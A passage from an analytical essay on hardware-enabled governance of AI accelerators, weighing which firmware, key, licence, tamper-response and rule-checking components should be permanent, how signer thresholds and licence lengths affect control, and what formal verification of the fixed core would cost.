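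Each chip signs its statements with a private key. If version 14 of the firmware contained code that read this key and sent it to the firmware's signers, they could forge statements from every chip that had installed that version, and no inspector could tell the forgeries from real statements. The hardware should therefore sign on request without ever releasing the key to the firmware. But version 14 could still request a signature on the claim that the chip is running version 13, so the boot code has to record the hash of the firmware it starts, and the signing circuit has to add that hash to every statement.

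Because a permanent key can't be replaced, inspectors can't trust a chip again once its key has leaked. They would have to remove it from their list, and the owner would need a new chip. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues put the keys in battery-powered registers but do not specify whether the firmware may read them.

A chip that enforces rules needs a circuit that can stop the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking its communications or throttling its power. Updatable firmware can decide when to stop the accelerator, but the wiring should be fixed, or an owner could get round it. The accelerator should also stay off until the guarantee processor authorizes it to run. If it ran by default, an owner could keep it running by crashing the guarantee processor. Because the circuit is fixed, nobody could repair it if it sometimes stopped the accelerator by mistake. A fixed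 circuit also gives little protection against dishonest signers, who could always approve rules that never stop the accelerator.

The table summarises these choices, together with the signers' keys and the tamper response, which need a longer discussion.

| Part | Danger if updates can change it | Danger if they cannot | flexHEG reports of 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boot code | An attacker removes all later checks; signers make their control permanent | Bugs last as long as the chip | Fixed by implication, through secure boot |
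| Signature check | Signers lower the threshold | A broken algorithm stays in use | Updatable for new files; start-up check left open |
| First trusted keys | A captured quorum locks out the other signers | Nobody can replace stolen or lost keys | Updatable |
| Version counter | Owners return to old rules | Signers cannot go back after a faulty update | Required; details left open |
| Clock | Licences expire early or never | The clock drifts | Required; adjustment left open |
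| Device's private key | Signers forge the chip's statements | A leaked key makes the chip untrustworthy | Erased after tampering; access by firmware left open |
| Stop circuit | The accelerator runs without permission | Nobody can repair a faulty circuit | Required for enforcement; the decision to stop is updatable |
| Tamper sensors and response | Signers destroy chips remotely or switch off the sensors | Nobody can correct sensors that raise false alarms | Separate from the guarantee processor, out of reach of updates |

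### Replacing stolen or lost keys

The flexHEG reports let updates replace the signers' keys, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that any three of five signers can approve an update, and that thieves have a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of copying each key in any year. If the keys are permanent, the chance that thieves have at least three of them after ten years is about 4.6 per cent. If the signers replace all five keys every year, thieves must copy three in the same year, and the chance over ten years falls to about 0.08 per cent. Replacing the keys helps even if nobody notices a theft. But the calculation assumes that thefts are independent, and a flaw in equipment that all the signers use could expose all five keys at once.

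If three of the five signers lose their permanent keys, no update can ever pass, and chips that depend on expiring licences eventually stop working. Petrie and colleagues mention both deleted and stolen keys among the open problems in the interim report.

The case against replaceable keys is that they can turn a temporary majority into a permanent one. If signers A, B and C can outvote D and E, they can approve an update that removes D and E from the list of signers. D can tell its data centres to refuse the update, but their chips will stop when their licences expire. With permanent keys, D and E would keep their votes and could form a new majority by winning over one of the others.

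One remedy is to require four signatures for any change to the list and keep three for ordinary updates. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different changes. The four-signature requirement would have to be part of the fixed core, though. If updates could replace the program that checks for the fourth signature, three signers could first replace that program and then the list.

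A higher threshold also makes lost keys more dangerous. With *n* signers, of whom *k* must agree, the scheme survives the theft of *k* − 1 keys and the loss of *n* − *k*. Requiring three of five signatures tolerates two thefts and two losses, whereas requiring four tolerates three thefts but only one loss. The two numbers add up to *n* − 1, so raising both requires more signers.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes three ways to handle the keys of a chip's owner, who signs the software that runs after ROM_EXT:

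- The manufacturer signs the next owner's keys. This allows recovery after a theft of the owner's keys, but the manufacturer decides who the next owner is.
- The current owner signs the next owner's keys. This resembles Dalrymple's "quorum to change the quorum", and a thief with the current owner's keys could transfer the chip to themselves.
- The manufacturer sets one owner permanently and disables transfers, so a theft can't be undone in this way.

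In all three cases the manufacturer still signs ROM_EXT, and the owner can't change that. The OpenTitan designers consider this an advantage, because somebody who buys a used device has to trust only the manufacturer and not the previous owners. Between rival states it would be a serious weakness, because even if the states in a treaty took the role of the owner, the manufacturer could still sign a version of ROM_EXT that ignored them. The states would have to control the manufacturer's keys, or make ROM_EXT permanent and give up the ability to repair it.

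A manufacturer can also prepare for key theft by installing spare keys. OpenTitan gives the manufacturer several public keys for redundancy. In Caliptra, fuses hold a fingerprint of the manufacturer's set of keys, and other fuses can revoke individual keys. An attacker can't add a key to a fixed set, so it is harder to take over than a replaceable list. But the spares eventually run out, somebody has to keep them safe for years, and a thief who could blow the revocation fuses could cancel the keys that weren't stolen.

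### Signatures that quantum computers could forge

Most devices today use signatures such as ECDSA, which relies on elliptic curves and would not withstand a sufficiently large quantum computer. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but Petrie and Aarne think that advances in AI could bring it closer.

The ability to replace the signature algorithm protects only the chips that signers move to a new algorithm before anyone can break the old one. A chip that misses the switch still uses the old check, so anyone with a quantum computer able to break it could sign an update for that chip. Expiring licences would not help, because the attacker could forge those too.

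Replacing Algorithm 1 is also useless if the boot code still relies on the old signatures. An owner could forge a signature, write their own firmware into the storage and restart the chip. The boot code's signature algorithm therefore has to stay secure for the chip's whole life, unless the boot code only compares hashes. The circuit that signs the chip's statements has the same problem, because the firmware can't read the private key and so can't sign with a newer algorithm. Petrie and Aarne would like this circuit to be quantum-resistant too.

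NIST standardised two suitable algorithms in 2024. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. *Secure Boot* describes start-up signatures that use ML-DSA-87, a version of ML-DSA, and that an OpenTitan coprocessor helps to verify. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes a hybrid of ECDSA and SLH-DSA for the Earl Grey chip. In a hybrid scheme, a device normally requires both signatures, so a forger has to break both algorithms. This protects against quantum computers and undiscovered flaws in the newer algorithm. The two documents may refer to different chips, but the difference suggests that the right permanent choice is not obvious even within one project.

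SLH-DSA seems the safer choice for a check that nobody can replace. The signers sign the hash of the firmware file, so an attacker who could produce a second file with the same hash could reuse their signatures for it, whatever the algorithm. SLH-DSA assumes little more than that this is impossible, while ML-DSA needs an additional assumption. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes compared with 64 for the version of ECDSA in Earl Grey, but a device that checks a few signatures when it starts can easily handle that.

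### Keeping updates away from the tamper response

The flexHEG researchers are most definite about the tamper response. The 2025 design separates it from the guarantee processor so that no one can trigger it remotely. The interim report already required that attackers should not be able to trigger it on many chips at once.

Petrie and Aarne insist that the firmware must not be able to trigger the tamper response, because that response, unlike a lapsed licence, may destroy the accelerator for good. They list three ways to destroy it: discharging capacitors into it, setting as many as millions of antifuses (one-time switches spread through the chip), or igniting a reactive material on its surface. If the firmware could trigger the response, a thief with three signing keys could destroy every chip that installed the thief's update.

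The drawback is that engineers have to get the sensors right before anyone has used them for long. The sensors may measure temperature, radiation, laser light and changes in supply voltage, and each needs a limit beyond which the device treats the reading as an attack. If one chip in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about ten a year. A cooling failure could push a whole hall of chips past the temperature limit at once.

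Letting updates adjust the limits would create two dangers. An update that lowered the temperature limit to 40°C would remotely destroy every busy accelerator. An update that raised the limits would let signers effectively disable the sensors on their own chips before opening them. Restricting adjustments to a narrow fixed range would reduce both dangers, but the engineers would have to choose the range correctly in advance.

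Separate wiring does not prevent every remote attack either. Hostile firmware could run the accelerator as hot as possible, or switch it on and off to disturb the supply voltage, until the sensors falsely detected an intruder. The sensors' limits would have to be set beyond any temperature or voltage change the accelerator can cause. That may leave little room for detecting physical tampering, since Petrie and colleagues warn in the interim report that high GPU temperatures may affect the sensors' calibration.

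The separation must also allow signals in only one direction, from the enclosure's sensors to the guarantee processor. The enclosure needs these signals to erase the keys in the processor.

Since destruction is optional, the manufacturer would have to choose the setting before sale, for example with a fuse. If updates could change it, three signers could switch off destruction for chips they intended to open.

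Even a perfectly calibrated response may limit the chip's life, because a dead battery can trigger it while the chip is unplugged. Petrie and colleagues suggest in the interim report that the battery could go outside the enclosure if operators have to replace it.

### The shortest list

If outsiders are to believe what a chip reports, four parts have to be permanent:

1. Boot code that checks all firmware before starting it and records its hash.
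2. A version counter that can only rise, and only by a limited step.
3. A signing circuit that never releases the device's private key and adds the recorded hash to every statement.
4. Tamper sensors and a tamper response that no update can reach.

A chip that enforces rules needs two more:

5. A circuit that keeps the accelerator off until the guarantee processor permits it to run.
6. A clock that neither the owner nor the signers can move by more than a small correction.

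Some details of this list are still disputed. OpenTitan's patching option shows that some designers hesitate to make even the boot code completely permanent, and it is unclear whether that code should verify signatures or compare hashes. The flexHEG reports don't include the limits on the counter's steps and the clock's corrections, and engineers may find better solutions.

Leaving the signers' keys out of the fixed core is the most disputed choice. Petrie's circuit for a chip licence makes the keys permanent, whereas the flexHEG reports make them replaceable. The risk of theft over a decade favours replaceable keys. There is a stronger case for fixing the rule that sets how many signers must agree to a replacement, because three signers could otherwise abolish it. Petrie and Aarne leave that rule updatable too. Dalrymple would also fix limits on what later rules may contain.

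## Who may change the rules, and whether the core can limit them

A fixed core could limit the signers by requiring a certain number of them to agree. It could also reject some rules even if all the signers agree, as Dalrymple wanted. Any chip can count signatures, but it can reject a rule this way only if it can detect what is wrong with the rule.

### How many can impose a rule and how many can block one

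Suppose seven states hold one key each, and chips accept a new rule set once five states have signed it. Any five can then impose a rule on the other two. Any three can block a rule, because the remaining four cannot reach five. In general, *k* of *n* signers can impose a rule and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If only two of the seven refuse, the other five can still pass the rule.)

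A lower threshold makes new rules easier to pass and harder to block. With four of seven, it takes four states to do either. With unanimity, a single state can block everything. The threshold should be more than half the signers. With three of seven, states A, B and C could approve one rule set while D, E and F approved a contradictory one. With five of seven, at least three states would have to sign both rule sets for that to happen. These figures hold only if five signers cannot vote to lower the threshold.

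### Who should hold the keys

Aarne and Petrie start from unanimity within a small group of signers, probably major states or blocs. A rule would pass only if every signer thought the risk justified it, so no faction could use the chips to pursue its own politics. However, the most risk-tolerant signer would set the limit. If six states want to cut it from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and the seventh does not, the limit stays at 10^26. Each additional signer makes this more likely and slows negotiations. Smaller states would have little reason to join an agreement in which they have no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving a bloc of them one joint key.

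Supermajority voting avoids giving any one state a veto, but major states are expected to resist it because it doesn't guarantee neutral rules. Five states could sign a rule that slows down a type of accelerator used mainly by the sixth, because of a political quarrel or to force it to share its technology. A major state would therefore demand enough votes to block a rule on its own.

Such demands can leave the other votes worthless. When a rule needs five of seven votes, a state needs three for a veto. If two large states get three votes each and a small state gets one, the large states can pass any rule together, but either of them with the small state has only four votes. The small state's key therefore never affects the outcome.

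Some people might want a supermajority to be able to overrule a powerful state, for example to prevent it from gaining too much power through AI. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be overruled. That condition is hard to meet, because the states that lead in AI have a fairly good idea which states would be overruled.

Requiring fewer signatures for small changes, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, makes disagreement less of an obstacle. If four signatures were enough to move the operation limit within an agreed range, blocking a small change would take four states instead of three, and states could adjust the limit as the technology changes without a new negotiation each time. But the states that lose the vote must be able to accept a limit at either end of the range. Between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, the longest permitted run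 on 10,000 chips varies from about 12 days to more than three years.

### When refusing to sign stops the chips

In most legislatures, the old law stays in force if nobody can agree on a new one, but chips with expiring licences stop if the licences aren't renewed. If renewing a licence takes the same five signatures as a new rule, the three states that can block a rule can also refuse to sign a renewal and so halt every chip, including those of the four states that want to continue.

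Aarne and Petrie expect signers to use this power to extract concessions. In the worst case they describe, a state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses every renewal, so its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running.

Their remedy lets some fraction of the signers extend the current rules. For seven states, we can work out the best number of signers. The table covers the case where five states have approved new rules and two have opposed them.

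| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | States that can halt all chips by refusing | Supporters of the new rules who must break their word to keep the old ones alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If extending the old rules takes only one or two signatures, the two opponents can keep extending them for their own chips, and the new rules bind only the states that wanted them. If it takes five, any three states can halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Three signatures seems the best compromise, because the two opponents cannot extend the old rules by themselves, and blocking an extension takes five states, which could halt the chips anyway by passing a new rule. For *n* states and a quorum of *k* for new rules, the same reasoning gives *n* − *k* + 1 signatures, which is one if new rules require unanimity.

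A state could still approve the new rules in public and secretly help to extend the old ones, as signer D did in the earlier example. If four signatures were required, two states would have to cheat, but then four could halt all the chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the reverse for individual licences. A licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a device, so an owner would be shut down only if all of them refused. This would protect a company that has fallen out with one government, but it would also let one government license a chip that all the others wanted to stop.

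Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto as it is. Advanced AI might affect all of humanity, so one could argue that its development should continue only while every major party consents. A group of states could use its veto to demand stricter safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits. But a dispute about research would also switch off chips in hospitals. Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be more workable if it covered only chips used for AI research and development.

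### Ten minutes, three months or a year

The length of a licence determines how quickly new rules or a refusal to renew takes effect. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 chips that together perform 10^19 operations a second and assumes the owner renewed just before the rules changed.

| Licence valid for | Renewals per year | Operations possible under the old rules | Longest interruption in deliveries the chips can survive |
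|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | About 52,600 | 6 × 10^21 | Ten minutes |
| Three months | 4 | 7.8 × 10^25 | Three months |
| One year | 1 | 3.2 × 10^26 | One year |

With yearly licences, an owner could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations after the signers had cut the limit to 10^25. With ten-minute licences, the owner could do almost no training above the new limit, but a broken antenna would stop the data centre before anyone could repair the antenna. A chip that receives no licence cannot distinguish a blocked signal from failed equipment, so any time allowed for repairs can also be used to evade a new limit.

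The burden on operators depends on how licences are delivered. Somebody can carry four licences a year into an isolated data centre on a memory stick, but licences that last ten minutes need a permanent incoming channel, such as a data diode.

Short licences are also a burden on the signers. If five states have to sign every ten minutes, they produce about 263,000 signatures a year, too many for officials to consider individually. Computers would have to hold the keys and sign automatically, which would make the keys easier to steal than ones taken out of a safe four times a year. The states could use separate keys for licences and rules, so that a thief with the licence keys could keep the old rules in force but not write new ones.

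If five governments need a month to agree on the emergency response that Dalrymple wanted, it makes little difference whether the chips then take ten minutes or a day to carry it out. A fast response would help most if the states had agreed in advance on what to do in certain emergencies. But it would also let three hostile signers stop every chip within ten minutes, whereas a three-month licence leaves time to negotiate. For most chips, a licence of close to three months seems better.

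The update interval in the interim report by Petrie and colleagues is adjustable. Five of the seven states could therefore shorten it from three months to ten minutes with a single update, which would leave the other two much more exposed to a refusal. The core could prevent this by enforcing a permanent minimum of, say, 30 days, but that would also rule out Dalrymple's emergency response.

### Limits on a number

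The chip can easily enforce a minimum licence length because it has a clock. It subtracts the start date from the expiry date and rejects the licence if the result is below 30 days. The core can enforce limits on signatures and version numbers just as well. It enforces limits less reliably when they depend on measurements made by the replaceable part of the firmware.

In the earlier example of a promise never to restrict models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, the core can reject any rule set whose threshold is below that number. But signers who want to restrict smaller models can leave the threshold alone and change what the program counts.

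Petrie and Aarne's proposed counting method shows how much room there is for this. Each guarantee processor lists all the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with the latest known operation count for each, and adds up the list. The separate entries prevent it from counting the same work twice. For example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

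The error grows with every exchange. If two chips do equal amounts of work, swap results and add each other's totals to their own, then after ten rounds each total is about 100 times the number of operations they have performed. An update that replaced the list with a running total would therefore restrict some models trained with only 10^22 operations, even though the threshold in the file would still be 10^24.

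Anyone who read the code would see that a change like that was wrong, but other changes would be harder to judge. For example, Petrie and Aarne's method may miss failed attempts to generate training examples, because the chips never send those results anywhere. Including them would raise the count, and one could reasonably argue that they are part of the compute used to make the model. The core can't treat every new definition as an attempt to cheat, since new training techniques will sometimes need one.

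The signers could also leave the count alone and add another condition. A developer might disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that chips could wait months before using it. They would exempt small amounts of data. If an update removed that exemption, a developer without an auditor would have to wait months to train even a tiny model.

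To make the promise reliable, the engineers would have to put the counter into the core and have the core allow every computation below 10^24 operations, whatever the rule set required. Nobody could then redefine the count, even to correct a mistake in it.

### Limits on meaning

If the signers promise that no rule will ever make a chip report to an authority, the core cannot enforce that promise by comparing numbers. It would need a formal language in which signers write every rule, a definition of "reporting" in that language, and a permanent program that checks each new rule set against the definition before running it.

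The definition is hard to write. If the drafters forbade the rule program to send messages, the signers could still write a rule under which a chip runs only workloads on a signed list, and add a workload to the list only after its owner has submitted the code. Like the compulsory log in the earlier example, this gets the information from the owner instead of the chip.

If the drafters respond by forbidding rules that depend on outside information, they also forbid licences. They could allow information that is the same for all chips, such as a common licence, but that would also allow the list of approved workloads, which is the same for all chips.

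Location rules cause similar trouble. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that restrict themselves unless they can contact a trusted server nearby. Even from an empty message, the server's operator could learn that a chip is in use, and the operator could shut down a particular chip by not replying to it. Anonymous messages would help, but the operator might refuse to answer them. Dalrymple's satellite signals would serve the same purpose without any outgoing message, so a good definition would have to permit satellite checks and forbid server checks.

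Some promises may have no workable definition. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. A rule that slows one type of accelerator doesn't mention any state, and people can see whom it harms only if they know who uses those accelerators.

Rice's theorem also limits what the core can check. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem in connection with AI workloads and are unsure how much it matters there, but it applies equally to rule sets written as ordinary programs. The core could avoid the problem by accepting only rule sets that it can prove harmless, or only those written in a very simple language, but it would then reject some useful rules too. These would probably include a rule that requires a large AI model to test new systems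 before their release, because nobody can prove much about how such a model behaves.

### Is a permanent check on later rules feasible?

These difficulties explain why Petrie and colleagues judged a permanent check on later rules most likely infeasible on early devices. Nobody could repair the checking program. If it wrongly accepted a forbidden rule, the owners would lose their protection. If it wrongly rejected a necessary one, the signers would be stuck with the old rules for as long as the chips were in use. A permanent check also conflicts with an earlier aim, set out in the August 2024 memo, of giving rule-makers as much flexibility as possible.

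Dalrymple is one of the authors of this assessment, so he presumably accepts it for early devices. But his side has several good replies.

Enforcing the ban on covert reporting may not require the core to understand the rules. Engineers could isolate the rule program so that its only output is a signal to allow or block a computation, and a data diode could stop any data from leaving the building. The HACMS engineers enforced this kind of property through the structure of the system. This isolation would also prevent the rule program from doing some things for the owner, such as writing a detailed receipt.

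The permanent program also doesn't have to be permanent from the first day. Dalrymple requires that updates be *able* to narrow the range of later rules irreversibly. The signers could use the interpreter as ordinary firmware for several years, fix the bugs they found, and only then blow a fuse that prevented further changes. This seems the strongest reply, because only the fuse and its wiring would have to be right at the start. The power to freeze the firmware would be dangerous if five states could use it against the other two, so it should probably require all seven signatures.

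Dalrymple also expects AI to make formal verification much less laborious. The signers could then attach to each new rule set a proof that it complies with their promises, and the core would only have to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. People could also use AI to prove the permanent program correct before they froze it. The signers would still have to decide what counts as reporting, though AI might find loopholes in their definition before they adopted it.

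Rule-makers may be politically reluctant to bind themselves, but they would have a reason to do so if other states refused to join without such a guarantee.

The replies are convincing for covert reporting and for limits on time or signatures, but much weaker for rules that pressure owners into reporting, such as the list of approved workloads. Even a perfect core would give limited protection against such rules, because an owner's government can demand logs by law anyway. The protection would matter mostly against foreign signers, who have no legal power over the owner.

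### Rules that can only become looser

Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, more feasible than other restrictions on future rules. The simplest way to build it is to leave out forced updates. Owners would then install a new version only if it let them do something they couldn't do before, so they wouldn't install an abusive rule. But the signers also couldn't make owners install a fix if the original version failed to block something it should.

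If the rule set of a chip with forced updates were a list of permitted workloads, the core could enforce a ratchet by accepting a new list only if it contained every entry on the old one. Any processor can make this check, but no general method can decide which of two arbitrary programs is more permissive.

Aarne and Petrie describe how a ratchet could be used after a serious AI accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. New chips would block every workload above a moderate number of operations, and the signing governments would add exceptions as they learned which workloads were safe. The first chips might go only to data centres that run approved models. Research could move to the new chips later, after a general pause.

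The weakness is that nobody could lower the original threshold, even if better algorithms eventually made computations below it dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that older chips without any controls will cause the same problem anyway. But this matters less as those chips wear out, while the ratcheted chips keep their threshold for as long as they run.

### Baseline rules

With baseline rules, the core guarantees a minimum amount of computation and does not need to evaluate new rules. The signers can set any rules they like for computation above that minimum. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computation that a chip could always allow after its licence or rule set expired.

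- **Small clusters.** If the guarantee processors can confirm that a chip belongs to a small group with little bandwidth to the outside, the chip may run anything. The bandwidth limit is necessary because an owner could otherwise join many small groups into a large one.
- **Approved workloads.** Authorities can sign a particular workload as safe, for example a certain model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Chips may then run it for ever, on clusters of any size.

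Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. The signers could never censor small models everywhere, because owners could always run them on small clusters. A refusal to renew licences would also do much less damage. Three hostile states could still interrupt the training of large models, but hospitals could keep using approved ones, so the signers might not need a separate procedure for extensions. Supermajority voting would also be easier to accept, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the baseline would satisfy major states, which would not want to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

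Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could approve the most popular models, so that most chips running them would need no licence. Only owners who wanted to develop new models would have to apply for one. This would also come close to the veto limited to research chips.

The disadvantage is that nobody can reliably close a loophole in the baseline. Any owner can switch to the baseline at any time by letting the licence expire, and can then use its loopholes however strict the current rules are. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 64 chips, and a bug in the bandwidth check lets clusters exchange data freely. The owner of 10,000 chips could divide them into 157 clusters, let the licences lapse and train a model of any size. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect baseline rules to come after the first devices, if at all.

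Owners might get around the size limit even without a bug, by training several models on separate clusters and combining the results. Petrie and colleagues discuss this problem for models whose weights leave the controlled chips, and guess that combining such models is unlikely to help more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. If the same guess holds for small clusters, a cautious designer could set the limit at a tenth of the danger level. But the baseline would then depend permanently on a guess.

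People may discover years after a model is approved that it helps with something dangerous, and no vote could withdraw the approval. If a single state could approve workloads, it could exempt its own forbidden projects. The seven states would therefore have good reason to require all seven signatures for approvals, even if five were enough for ordinary rules.

### Choosing the level

The right size for the small clusters depends on how long the chips will be in use. In the next table, each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, as before, and better algorithms every year halve the operations needed for a given capability. The halving rate is invented, but it is undisputed that better algorithms reduce the operations needed.

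| Chips allowed in a cluster | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Operations in one year | Equivalent after five years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50 years | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| 256 | 12 years | 8.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

If 10^26 operations is the danger level today, all three cluster sizes look safe for a one-year run. After five years, a cluster of 256 chips could pass the equivalent of that level within a year, and only the cluster of 64 would still be below it. With the tenfold margin for combined models, even 64 chips would be too many.

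Aarne and Petrie suggest instead setting the baseline at the amount of computing power that malicious actors could get anyway, for instance from small clusters of consumer graphics cards. A stricter baseline would restrict honest owners without stopping malicious actors. The amount available to them will probably grow as consumer hardware improves, so a fixed baseline would gradually fall below it, which is safer than exceeding it.

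Petrie and Aarne mention a baseline that slows the accelerator down instead of limiting the size of the cluster. It would be simpler, because a chip could enforce it without information about its neighbours. But an owner could make up for the lost speed with more chips. If the baseline cut the speed to a tenth, 10,000 chips would need more than three years for 10^26 operations, but 100,000 chips would need only 116 days. Slowing the chips down would make a forbidden run more expensive, but it wouldn't prevent the run, as a limit on cluster size is meant to.

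Petrie and Aarne note that the baseline's level is hard to choose. A generous baseline leaves little for the signers to govern, and a very strict one is almost the same as having none. The signers can correct a baseline that is too strict by publishing a more generous one, which owners will gladly install, but nobody can take back one that is too generous. Starting with a strict baseline therefore makes sense, although owners would then depend on the signers' goodwill for anything more, much as they would without a baseline.

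## How small the core can be

The fixed core can be tiny, but the trusted part grows with the rules the chip must enforce. About 40,000 transistors are enough to check whether a licence is current. To count the operations used to train a model on 10,000 chips, the devices also need encrypted links, a shared log and a processor that can repeat some of the accelerator's work.

### A licence check in 40,000 transistors

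The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's design for a chip licence, are close to the lower limit on size. Each block needs a random number generator to make the nonce, a circuit to check the licence's signature, and a counter for the remaining allowance. One published generator uses only 70 transistors. The signature circuit takes up nearly all the space. Compact ECDSA circuits have fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

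The blocks do not have to remember old licences, because a random 128-bit nonce almost never repeats. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.7 × 10^12 licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 10^-26. (Petrie's own figures are ten times as high because of a slip in the multiplication.)

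Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography at all. The manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into the block, and the authority keeps a copy. The nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. About 100 licences in five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so an attacker who had collected them all would still have to guess around 25 of the 50. With a delay of one second per guess, that would take about a year. The authority has to store the secrets, though. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip worked this way, it would hold 12.5 megabytes for each chip, and a thief with the file could license every chip in it.

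These blocks run no program, so they contain no code that an owner could replace. But they can only switch a chip on or off. A block can't detect whether its chip is working alone or with 10,000 others, so it can't enforce a limit of 10^26 operations on a training run. It also checks only one signature, so states that want to share control must do so outside the chip, through a system that requires several of them to cooperate before anyone can use the signing key. That system has to be trusted too, even though it is outside the fixed core.

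The layout of the accelerator matters too. If some route through the chip avoided all the blocks, an owner could write programs that used only that route. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that several blocks control every path. The blocks cover 0.5 per cent of the chip, but the auditors have to check the rest of it too.

### Boot code and the chip around it

A chip that accepts new rules needs a processor to run them and boot code to check them. OpenTitan's chip specification lists 32 kilobytes of read-only memory for this code in Earl Grey, its stand-alone security chip. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification for Caliptra lists 96 kilobytes of read-only memory, although the address range beside that figure covers only 48. Caliptra also has 256 kilobytes of memory for instructions and another 256 for data, so its replaceable firmware can be more than twice as large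 as its fixed code.

The circuits around the code take up more space than a licence check, but still little compared with an accelerator. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a chip design of 7.28 square millimetres in which OpenTitan occupies the largest part. The controller for its flash memory accounts for about 35 per cent of OpenTitan's area, and the largest cryptographic coprocessor for about 11 per cent. OpenTitan was too big for small embedded chips without further cuts, but an H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so even the whole 7.28 square millimetre design would cover less than 1 per cent of it. OpenTitan also comes in versions for different locations. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains it, lists Earl Grey as a separate chip, Darjeeling as a block inside a larger chip, and Peppermint for chips with little space or energy to spare.

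On an accelerator, then, the amount of code that people have to check matters more than the area.

### What a proof costs

The best-known benchmark is seL4, the verified microkernel from the HACMS helicopter. When its developers finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the kernel and the rest into reusable tools. The kernel work alone took roughly 1.3 person-years per 1,000 lines.

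A rough calculation suggests that boot code is small enough to verify formally. Instructions on OpenTitan's processor take up two or four bytes, so 32 kilobytes of boot code hold 8,000 to 16,000 of them, or perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 lines of C. At the seL4 rate, a proof would take about three to five person-years. Caliptra's replaceable firmware could be eight times as large as OpenTitan's boot code, and proving it would take 20 to 40 person-years. A program of 80,000 lines, the size of the rewritten quadcopter software, would need about 100. These figures assume that effort grows in proportion to the amount of code, but large programs with many interacting parts probably take more effort per line. The figures also exclude the circuits, which need their own verification.

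Engineers have to prove the fixed core correct only once, but they have to repeat part of the work for every update to the rest. If the signers release new rules every three months, engineers have to update the proof that often too. AI would therefore help most with the replaceable part, and Dalrymple's hopes for proofs that take little work matter more there than for the boot code.

So far, published work on using AI to verify hardware security is modest in scope. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models at each stage of verification, from listing what a chip must protect to writing the material for a formal proof. Its case study focuses on one module of an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and circuits of roots of trust, the security blocks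 on which a device's other checks depend. Such agents can help remove bugs before a design becomes permanent, but they don't prove that none are left, and attackers can use them too.

Designers can also limit the damage done by programs that haven't been formally verified. Earl Grey 2, the next OpenTitan chip, adds an extension called CHERIoT, according to its datasheet. The extension makes the hardware check memory accesses, so many common programming errors stop the program before an attacker can exploit them. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's commercial GPUs already appears to be formally verified.

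### The interlock

Enforcing a rule about large training runs requires much more than boot code. Each accelerator on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, and only the data moving between accelerators shows that they are working on the same model. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the interlock mentioned earlier, because all traffic passes through it and the guarantee processor can use it to track where data comes from and goes.

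Data leaving one interlock must reach the next without anyone reading or altering it. Petrie and Aarne propose setting up the links as follows.

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can use a local table, or ask an outside authority that may refuse.
3. It generates a random session key, loads it into its encryption circuit, and sends a copy to each recipient, encrypted with that recipient's public key.
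4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

This also gives the device a way to limit cluster size, since a chip without the session key cannot take part. But the table of public keys must now be trusted too. Somebody who could add a false entry might pass off an ordinary computer as a guarantee processor and have it report that its data took no operations to produce. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

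Encryption has to be as fast as the links. For the standard method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. About 50 of these encrypt the data (14 rounds of about four operations each), and about 25 detect changes to it. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, which gives the following shares.

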